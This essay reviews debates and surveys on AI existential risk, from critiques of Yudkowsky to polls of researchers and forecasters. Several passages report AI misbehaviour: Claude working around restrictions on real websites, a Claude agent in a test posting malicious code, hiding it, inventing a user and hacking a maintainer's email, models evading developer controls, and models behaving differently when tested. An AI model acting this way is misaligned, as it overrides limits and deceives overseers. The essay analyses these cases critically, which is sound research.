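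### The charge that nothing could count against the theory

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the broadest attack on the founding arguments. They work at Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, so they have an obvious interest in the answer. They begin by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They complain that the alignment community has no standard argument to reply to, but they consider Yudkowsky its central figure, so they treat *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the nearest thing to an official case.

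Much of that book compares AI training with evolution. Evolution selected people for having children, but they ended up loving ice cream. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, training an AI system to be helpful will leave it with strange desires that nobody can predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only adjust genes, which hold very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they think it is more like a child's upbringing. A child raised where everyone thinks it's wrong to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

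Barnett and colleagues also object to the book's evidence. Its online appendix lists cases of AI systems that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming, flattered users or praised Hitler, and presents them as signs of alien drives. They reply that people do all these things too, and that such cases are rare even though millions of people use AI every day in situations the training data never covered.

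Barnett and colleagues' most serious complaint is that nothing seems to count against the theory, and they call the book's method closer to theology than to science. When AI systems behave badly, Yudkowsky and Soares take it as confirmation, and when the systems behave well, they say that training would make any system look friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

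The comparison with upbringing is better than the comparison with evolution in one respect, because training acts directly on the network. But it isn't entirely reassuring, since parents start with a human child and some children of honest parents still become dishonest adults. One reader of the essay thought "alien" was beside the point, because a superintelligent person with selfish aims would be dangerous too, and wished that Barnett and colleagues had strengthened the argument before trying to refute it.

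Some versions of the argument are stronger than Yudkowsky's. Carlsmith's report examines scheming without parables, and Shah's case for expecting AI systems with goals depends on economics, so refuting Yudkowsky's book doesn't refute either of them. It is reasonable to answer a bestseller, but treating it as representative of the whole field assumes that the field depends heavily on Yudkowsky, which is the point in dispute. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objected that it is unreasonable to dismiss an argument just because it isn't empirical. That is true of a valid proof, but the founding arguments turned out to depend on facts about training. Sempere has also said he distrusts long chains of reasoning built from imperfect concepts, and "goal" is an imperfect concept.

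Defenders' main reply is that some dangers would appear only in stronger systems. An AI system that can't win a fight with its developers has no reason to start one, so its good behaviour now may be weak evidence of how it will behave later. The strength of that evidence depends on how well a schemer, meaning a system that behaves well only until it could win, can hide. Suppose an honest system passes 99% of tests and a clumsy schemer passes 95%. A single pass is little evidence of honesty, but the honest system is about 60 times as likely to pass a hundred independent tests in a row. Today's models make plenty of mistakes and would probably be clumsy schemers, so Barnett and colleagues are right that their everyday good behaviour is some evidence of honesty. But if a schemer were good enough to pass every test until it could win, no number of tests would distinguish it from an honest system.

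Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems are strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over, much as Microsoft is hard to control but can't conquer the world. Developers could use that period to find and fix faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This would work less well if AI capabilities jumped suddenly. Even with gradual progress, faults would have to show up in time, and the fixes would have to work in situations nobody has tested.

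The essay also has the weakness it criticizes, because saying after the fact that blackmail and cheating fit "human drives" is no more a prediction than saying they fit alien ones. But its claim about repeated improvement does predict that companies will get better at controlling AI systems as the systems get stronger.

### How AI systems behaved in 2026

Observations of AI systems provide evidence about that prediction that doesn't depend on Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's arguments. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

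This is evidence for part of the basic argument. Developers wanted a system that would respect limits, but the one they got sometimes put finishing the task ahead of them. It isn't evidence of scheming, which would require the system to have hidden aims of its own, because training that rewards results could produce the same behaviour in a system with no plans beyond the current task. Turner accepted roughly this danger in 2024, and Barnett and colleagues also take such faults seriously.

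METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* the same month. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

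METR's reason matters more than its verdict. If good training were keeping the risk low, better training might keep it low in stronger systems, but protection that depends on weakness disappears as the systems improve. People who fear the move to stronger systems have been making this argument. Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgement, because it rests partly on examples that aren't public. But METR agreed that the current risk was low, which a group determined to frighten people would have been unlikely to do.

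Researchers have also begun to measure how far good behaviour spreads beyond the cases a model trained on, a question the counting argument addressed by reasoning alone. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on explanations of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its behaviour on that test but not in separate audits.

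The advice experiment is encouraging for the optimists, because a model that had learned only surface habits wouldn't have carried them over from advising to acting. The failed version is more worrying, because a company that looked only at the test score would have thought it had solved the problem. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings.

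Neither side of the old dispute predicted this mixture. Networks do learn more than their training examples, as Belrose and Pope said, but a network that learns the general rule for addition may not learn the general rule for honesty. Ruth might reasonably raise the estimate for her second step from 40% back to 60%, which would raise her total from 12% to about 17%. These results don't help her much with the last step, whether people would lose a conflict with AI.

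### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Researchers who expect to find scheming may see it where there is none. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared the study of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

The ape experiments began well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Koko, a gorilla, learned more than a thousand signs. But the researchers often lived with their animals and loved them, and they wrote down the most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would come up by chance.

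Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had hoped for the same result with his own chimpanzee, Nim. When he reviewed his videos of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and was a jumble of requests for an orange. The facts fit a mundane explanation, that Nim had learned that waving his hands got him fruit. After Terrace published, funding for the research collapsed.

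Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. In one kind of experiment, researchers give a model a goal, tell it that nothing else matters, and then let it discover that its developers want something different. Some models get round the developers' controls. This shows that a model can do so, but is much weaker evidence that it would without such forceful instructions. Summerfield and colleagues therefore separate capability from propensity, and call for control conditions that could tell them apart.

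Another risk is reading too much into a model's written reasoning. In one study, researchers slipped models a hint about the right answer. The hint often changed the answer, but the models mentioned it in their reasoning only 20–30% of the time. This may only show that written reasoning is a poor record of how the model reached its answer, much as people often give tidy reasons for choices they made on a hunch. Some people took it as a sign of deceit.

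The ape researchers misled themselves without anyone organising it, and alignment researchers have some of the same weaknesses. They know one another well, many expected scheming before they looked for it, and a dramatic example will get far more attention than a dull one. But AI companies also have a commercial reason to play down bad behaviour by their own products, and nobody had a similar reason to play down evidence that apes could learn language.

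The Anthropic incidents avoid part of the criticism because they involved real websites as well as invented stories. They are still anecdotes until someone compares them with the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong. Experiments that look for any failure at all have less need of that comparison. If a company says that its model never breaks a certain rule, for example, one clear violation refutes the claim.

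AI systems change much faster than apes, which makes the comparison less comforting. Terrace's negative result still holds because chimpanzees are no better at grammar now than Nim was. A negative result about the models of 2024 may not hold for those of 2026, which are much more capable and were trained differently. Mundane explanations of behaviour are also less reassuring for AI. Summerfield and colleagues compare Nim's begging to reward hacking. Whether Nim understood grammar made no practical difference, because all he could get was an orange, but an AI agent that gets round restrictions only because this was rewarded in training could still do a lot of damage.

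## Do alignment researchers share the most pessimistic views?

If alignment researchers took their beliefs from a few writers, their risk estimates should cluster near those writers' own. MIRI holds the most pessimistic view of any well-known institute. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, states that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

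That claim is conditional, so a researcher could accept it and still give a modest estimate of the overall risk if she expects governments to stop the companies or somebody to find better methods in time. But a community that had adopted Yudkowsky's outlook, including his 99.5%, would give very high estimates.

### Two surveys from before ChatGPT

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, most of them at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres. Forty-four replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. One person answered 2% and another 96% (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*).

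| Stated affiliation | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Another organisation | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| None given | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone | 44 | 40% | 30% |

MIRI staff gave estimates fairly close to Yudkowsky's, but people who named another employer did not. Those at OpenAI gave an average estimate of about 21%. The agreement within MIRI doesn't prove that Yudkowsky persuaded his colleagues, since people who share his outlook are more likely to apply there.

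The 40% covers more than extinction. One respondent complained that the question could include a future far better than the present if it might have been better still. Another answered 50% but said a narrower reading would lower the figure to about 15%. The 73 people who didn't reply could also have changed the result a lot. If they had averaged 15%, the mean for all 117 would have been about 24%. Bensinger also warned that some respondents might have leaned towards high answers because they knew he thought the risk was high.

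Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, had surveyed a similar group the previous August, and 75 of 135 people replied. The respondents' mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, and the median was 10%. These figures should have been higher than Bensinger's, because the question also covered wars and deliberate misuse of AI.

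Part of the gap comes from who answered. Of the people who stated an affiliation, five out of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one out of 43 in the other survey. The 27 averaged about 37%. If MIRI's share had been one in 43, with the same average answers from MIRI and non-MIRI respondents, the overall average would have been about 29%, closing more than half of the gap. Leaving MIRI out would have lowered the average by nearly ten percentage points. A survey's organiser can therefore change the result substantially by deciding whether to invite one small institute.

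The answer scales may explain some of the remaining difference. Bensinger let people write any number. Clarke and his colleagues offered a list that started at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. This may have made low answers seem more normal. They also invited people from more organisations that didn't specialise in advanced AI. Neither survey is clearly better, and with samples this small, a few different replies would have changed the averages noticeably.

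### Which catastrophe do they expect?

Clarke and colleagues also asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of these explanations was:

- A single hostile AI system quickly became capable of dominating the world. The survey called this the "Superintelligence" scenario, after Bostrom's book.
- Developers accidentally trained many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems later turned against people.
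- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about, and people permanently lost some of their influence over the future.
- AI made a war between humans much worse.
- Someone deliberately misused AI.

The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for something else. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would therefore put the chance of the "Superintelligence" scenario at about 1%. The three scenarios in which AI systems have the wrong goals together had a median of 50%. Misalignment was therefore a major worry, but the version that made Bostrom and Yudkowsky famous was a small part of it.

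Respondents disagreed widely. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Their confidence in their answers was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. Clarke and his colleagues cautioned that some may only have decided that another disaster would come first. Still, if respondents were mainly deferring to the founders, they would probably have held on to the founders' scenario. Some may have begun deferring to Christiano instead, since the second and third scenarios come from his 2019 essay. But that wouldn't explain the 20% for "something else", which included scenarios that nobody had yet described in public.

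### What researchers think their colleagues believe

In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, whom it recruited mostly through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compared what people believed with what they thought the community believed. They were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues favoured, but made some large mistakes about other things. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.)

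| Subject | What researchers thought | What they expected others to think |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most didn't expect it | Most would expect it |
| Alignment research and making AI more capable | The two are compatible | They are mutually exclusive |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | More hopeful | Less hopeful |

Researchers thought the community was gloomier about timing and progress than it was. Bensinger had similarly overestimated researchers' pessimism. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see a more than 10% chance that humanity would permanently lose much of its future by failing to solve technical safety problems. Only 11 of the 19 who qualified gave a chance above 10% on the closest question he asked. If his figure had been right, a result that low would occur only about 2% of the time. He thought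 this was partly because the field had changed since he made the prediction in 2017.

These mistakes could raise people's estimates even if nobody follows Yudkowsky. Suppose every researcher privately puts the risk at 10% but thinks the others say 40%. If each moves halfway towards that imaginary consensus, they all end up at 25%, and the next survey appears to confirm that the community is worried. AE Studio didn't publish risk estimates, so its survey can't show whether this has happened.

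AE Studio found the same pattern among about 250 effective altruists who didn't work on alignment. Most called AI risk a "somewhat promising" cause, but they expected the movement to call it "very promising". Funding matched the view they expected better than the view they held, so they may have been judging the movement's opinions by its largest funders' spending.

In 2024, most alignment researchers expected AGI to take more than five years but believed their colleagues expected it sooner. After the progress of 2026, the shorter timelines they attributed to their colleagues look more accurate than their own.

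AE Studio also concluded from written comments that people saw the field as insular and "overly influenced by a few thought leaders". *Big Picture AI Safety* reports similar complaints. But AE Studio had a language model summarise the comments and then chose the points it found most important, so the result doesn't show how many people complained. AE Studio also favours neglected approaches to alignment, which gives it a reason to notice complaints about narrowness.

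More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, but people can support that without sharing MIRI's forecast. Even a 10% chance of losing control of the world would make many people want a pause.

### Surveys from 2026

The most useful recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-based event for people leading work on existential risk. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more, and one gave as little as 5%.

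| Survey | Event | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, no deadline | 23% | 10% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | A drastically less valuable future because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended, no deadline | 40% | 30% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 34% | 25% |

The three surveys covered different people and different events, so they can't show whether the community has become more worried. In all three, the typical estimate is far below Yudkowsky's and far above Hanson's 1%.

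The summit's attendees were not preoccupied with Yudkowsky's scenario either. When asked where the community should put more or less effort, they leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, but 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI.

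One critic called the survey an echo chamber. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos by leading figures in the same circle, and then presented their answers as the views of the field. Several of those memos had argued for more attention to human takeovers. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The criticism is a good reason to distrust the result about priorities, but it matters less for the risk estimates, because people who had all absorbed the same view would hardly have given answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

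Polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, are much less informative about the risk of extinction. CaML put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers and then 15 to users of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement. It did not ask either group for a probability of catastrophe. The most relevant statement was that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was almost evenly split on this, while 84% of the forum voters agreed.

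The polls are weak evidence that the forum's ordinary users are more pessimistic than its experts, because the expert panel was unusual. Howie Lempel, a reader, counted about five members who worked mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI, another who focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more with similar interests. He doubted anyone would say that nearly half of core alignment researchers work on such things. CaML accepted the criticism and had described the polls as a way to start discussion. Forum users could also explain their votes publicly, so later voters could copy them.

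### Why the moderates have become more worried

Christiano's views have long been among the best-known alternatives to Yudkowsky's. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and advised people not to defer to his numbers. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that he opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

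Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and that a person would have about as much success stopping them as stopping the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he thought the risk over three years was "something like a coin flip" if companies developed AI as fast as they could. Days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also put the chance of superintelligence within that year at about one in three unless the industry slowed down. Patel noted that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

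Christiano gave reasons that other people can examine. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and to METR's findings about Anthropic. In Toronto he also described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, invented another user to argue for its request, and hacked the maintainer's email. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said AI systems can notice when people are testing them and change their behaviour.

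Judging by his numbers, Christiano has changed his mind mostly about timing. If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, a 10% risk of takeover and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply about a 30% chance of takeover once it exists. That is only moderately higher than his 22% from 2023, though the comparison is rough because the one-in-three figure assumed no slowdown. His coin flip also matches his 2023 estimate of about 50% if nobody made any policy effort to prevent a takeover. Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have outlined much the same picture in 2016, apart from the timing.

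This makes it less likely that he has simply absorbed other people's fear, since the evidence for faster progress is strong and he has responded to it about as one would expect. A sceptic could reply that a picture that has barely changed in ten years either was right all along or has never been seriously tested. The mathematical results can't settle which, because a system that proves theorems may still follow instructions. The GitHub incident is more relevant, but it was a single case.

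Other people's estimates moved at the same time, and not all independently. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people, including Christiano and the AI Futures Project, revising their timelines in response to the same METR report. If that report is wrong, all of their estimates will be wrong too, even if nobody copied anyone else. Christiano himself also influenced some people. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already begun to shorten his timelines because of recent events, but he wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that the podcast had pushed him further, and that Christiano's standing gave his words "considerable weight".

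Even so, people had a good reason to change their views without listening to any of the community's leaders. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, professional-standard forecasters and the general public had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly expected faster progress than occurred, and they were only slightly off. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he helped found 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

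People who follow the evidence shouldn't change their estimates predictably in one direction, because anyone who expects next year's news to make her more worried should be more worried already. By 2020 most of the researchers in Clarke's survey had become less worried about the best-known scenario, while in 2026 many people became more worried about the near future. It is mildly reassuring that views have moved in both directions, although the two changes concern different questions.

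### How people can disagree and still share a bias

Wide disagreement is good evidence that most alignment researchers aren't just repeating Yudkowsky's estimate, but being part of the community could still push everyone's estimate upwards.

Suppose five researchers would have put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% on their own, but years of reading the same forums and talking to worried friends quadrupled each person's odds.

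| Researcher | Alone | In the community |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% |
| B | 2% | 8% |
| C | 5% | 17% |
| D | 10% | 31% |
| E | 20% | 50% |

The researchers still disagree, and by more percentage points than before. Researcher E can truthfully say that A has put the risk far lower for years and that nobody minded. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would find a healthy range of opinion and no sign of the push. Surveying a thousand similar people wouldn't reveal the push either, because a shared bias doesn't average out. Correlated opinions carry so little information for the same reason.

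Selection in who joins and stays in the field can produce the same pattern without changing anyone's mind. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* objected to citing surveys of researchers who work on long-term AI as if those surveys had no selection effects.

Nobody knows how large either effect is, but we can calculate what a guess would imply. Undoing a fourfold increase in the odds would reduce the median in Clarke's survey from 10% to about 3%, and the summit's median from 25% to about 8%. For the summit's median to be below 1% without the community's influence, the community would have had to multiply its members' odds by more than 30. That would be a very strong influence for a group whose members can't agree on which disaster to expect, but measuring its actual strength would require evidence from people the community hasn't influenced.

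## Do people outside the community reach the same view?

AI researchers, professional forecasters, company employees and government officials have given opinions on AI risk, and they don't necessarily belong to the alignment community. None of these groups is fully independent of it, because by 2026 nearly everyone who follows AI has encountered its arguments. But some groups have had much less contact with the community than others.

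### Machine-learning researchers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in autumn 2023 to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people. Nearly all respondents answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

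| Cause | By when | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | No date | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | No date | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The typical AI researcher's figure of 5% is therefore much lower than the 25% median among the alignment leaders at the 2026 summit. But it is still far too high for anyone who, like Huang, thinks the danger is "complete nonsense".

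The answers aren't very consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than ruin from AI advances in general, yet its median was twice as high. Grace and her colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the difference probably came from the wording. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. The 5% is therefore best read as meaning unlikely but not negligible.

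Most of these researchers don't share the community's outlook. About 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Of eleven traits that at least some leading AI systems might have by 2043, they rated seeking power the least likely, although it is the third step of the basic argument. And 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. They apparently reached their 5% estimate without being much persuaded by the people who worry most.

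### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the 20,000 people invited to take the survey, but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that machines would one day be able to outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion, and he doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

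The survey questions came from people close to the community. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys at the research group AI Impacts, has also defended a version of the coherence argument. Open Philanthropy has helped fund the group.

Still, the complaint about assumptions applies to only some of the questions. The three in the table don't require respondents to assume that such machines will exist. A separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes did, and its median answer was also 5%.

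AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to reply. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only about 10% said they had a particular interest in how smarter-than-human machines would affect society. Most persuasively, respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" had the same median as everyone else. The 5% median therefore can't be the result of alignment researchers replying in disproportionate numbers.

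But a researcher who can't remember thinking about superhuman machines hasn't checked anyone's argument, so their 5% may be little more than a guess. Such guesses can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an earlier study, members of the public put the risk of extinction from AI at about 5% when asked for a percentage. When the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for odds, the typical answer was about 1 in 15 million. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, partly because those who have thought most about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers.

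We also cannot know what the other 85% would have said. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that busy senior people generally would do the same. But AI Impacts found that researchers who earned their first degree in Asia replied less often than others and gave higher estimates, so correcting for that would raise the result.

Before a Harvard event on AI risk, attendees answered nearly the same question with a median between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That is around ten times the researchers' figure and even higher than the alignment leaders' median. The attendees answered more than two years later, and their question differed slightly, but the gap is so large that most of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

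AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace was still describing the results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers now look dated, at least about what AI can do. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it solved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in three.

This might not change their estimate of the risk. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the risk stayed the same. Perhaps they think the danger doesn't depend on when such machines arrive, or perhaps their 5% estimate was never closely connected to their other beliefs about AI.

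### Does knowledge bring concern?

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the danger. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group knew less about AI safety concepts, and the least worried respondents were the least familiar with them.

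The survey's best-known result is that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone can think researchers should take a danger seriously and still find the warnings about it exaggerated. "Catastrophic" also covers many disasters that would leave most people alive.

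Field suggests that better explanations of AI safety would help, which assumes that learning about the subject makes people worry. The opposite is just as plausible: worried people may be the ones who bother to study it. Suppose a survey of 100 experts produced these numbers:

| | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Know the arguments | 30 | 10 |
| Don't know them | 15 | 45 |

Three quarters of the people who know the arguments are worried, compared with a quarter of the rest. In a sample of 100 people, 40 of whom know the arguments, perhaps a quarter of each group was worried at the start, and studying the arguments convinced another 20 people. Or perhaps 45 people were already worried, and 30 of them read about the arguments, compared with only 10 of the other 55. The survey results would be the same in both cases, even though in the second the reading changed nobody's mind.

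Larger samples don't solve this. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found in AI Impacts' 2022 data that researchers who had thought more about superhuman AI were more concerned. The same two explanations fit this pattern, as does a third, that people who read about AI risk mostly read authors who fear it. Trammell's model of who keeps listening would also produce it.

Randomly assigning what people read would separate these explanations. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including one by Russell and a news story that didn't mention extinction. But fewer than 30 people read each text, so only a large effect would have been easy to detect. Reading a short passage is also a poor substitute for years of study.

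Field isn't a neutral observer either. He did the work on an AI safety fellowship, recruited most of his safety researchers from the same fellowship, and warned that scepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic". He did report, however, that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others did. If knowing less about alignment research counts against the sceptics' view, this gap should count against the worried respondents' view too.

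### Superforecasters

Superforecasters have unusually accurate records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Few of them have careers or friendships that depend on AI risk, which makes them a useful outside check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought 169 superforecasters and specialists together in a tournament on threats to humanity. About 30 of the specialists were AI experts who gave estimates of AI risk. The medians for 2100 were:

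| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but they weren't a representative sample of AI researchers. About 42% of all the tournament's specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the comparison is partly between the alignment community and outsiders.

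However, when the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, both groups gave the largest share to AI risk.

The participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither side changed the other's views much. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, the same mistake that AE Studio found among alignment researchers. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for confirming evidence when nobody can soon prove them wrong.

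That may be true, but it applies to both sides, since the superforecasters didn't change their minds either. Someone who believes that AI will be harmless until it is very powerful should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, so the pattern looks suspicious only to someone who already doubts that belief.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group, chosen because its members disagreed strongly. Eleven were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended them. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking, while the typical worried participant spent 31.

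The sceptics and the worriers estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. Some worriers said they had lowered their estimates for reasons unrelated to the project, such as the attention AI began to get from governments after GPT-4.

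The sceptics' continued disagreement counts against the idea that anyone who hears the whole case will accept it. They stayed past the first round, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worriers pointed to the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived.

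Events weren't expected to settle the disagreement soon, either. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could survive on their own and avoid being switched off. Even learning the answer to that question was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

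The two groups agreed far more about the long run. The sceptics put a 30% chance, and the worriers 40%, on AI doing severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population, or people living very unhappy lives. A difference of more than 150-fold almost disappeared when the question covered more time and more kinds of disaster. Many of the sceptics therefore doubted that AI would kill everyone this century but didn't think it was safe.

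### Who predicted AI better?

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. Four of those were about AI progress, and both groups had underestimated that progress, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Each figure below is the probability a group had assigned to the actual outcome.

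| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

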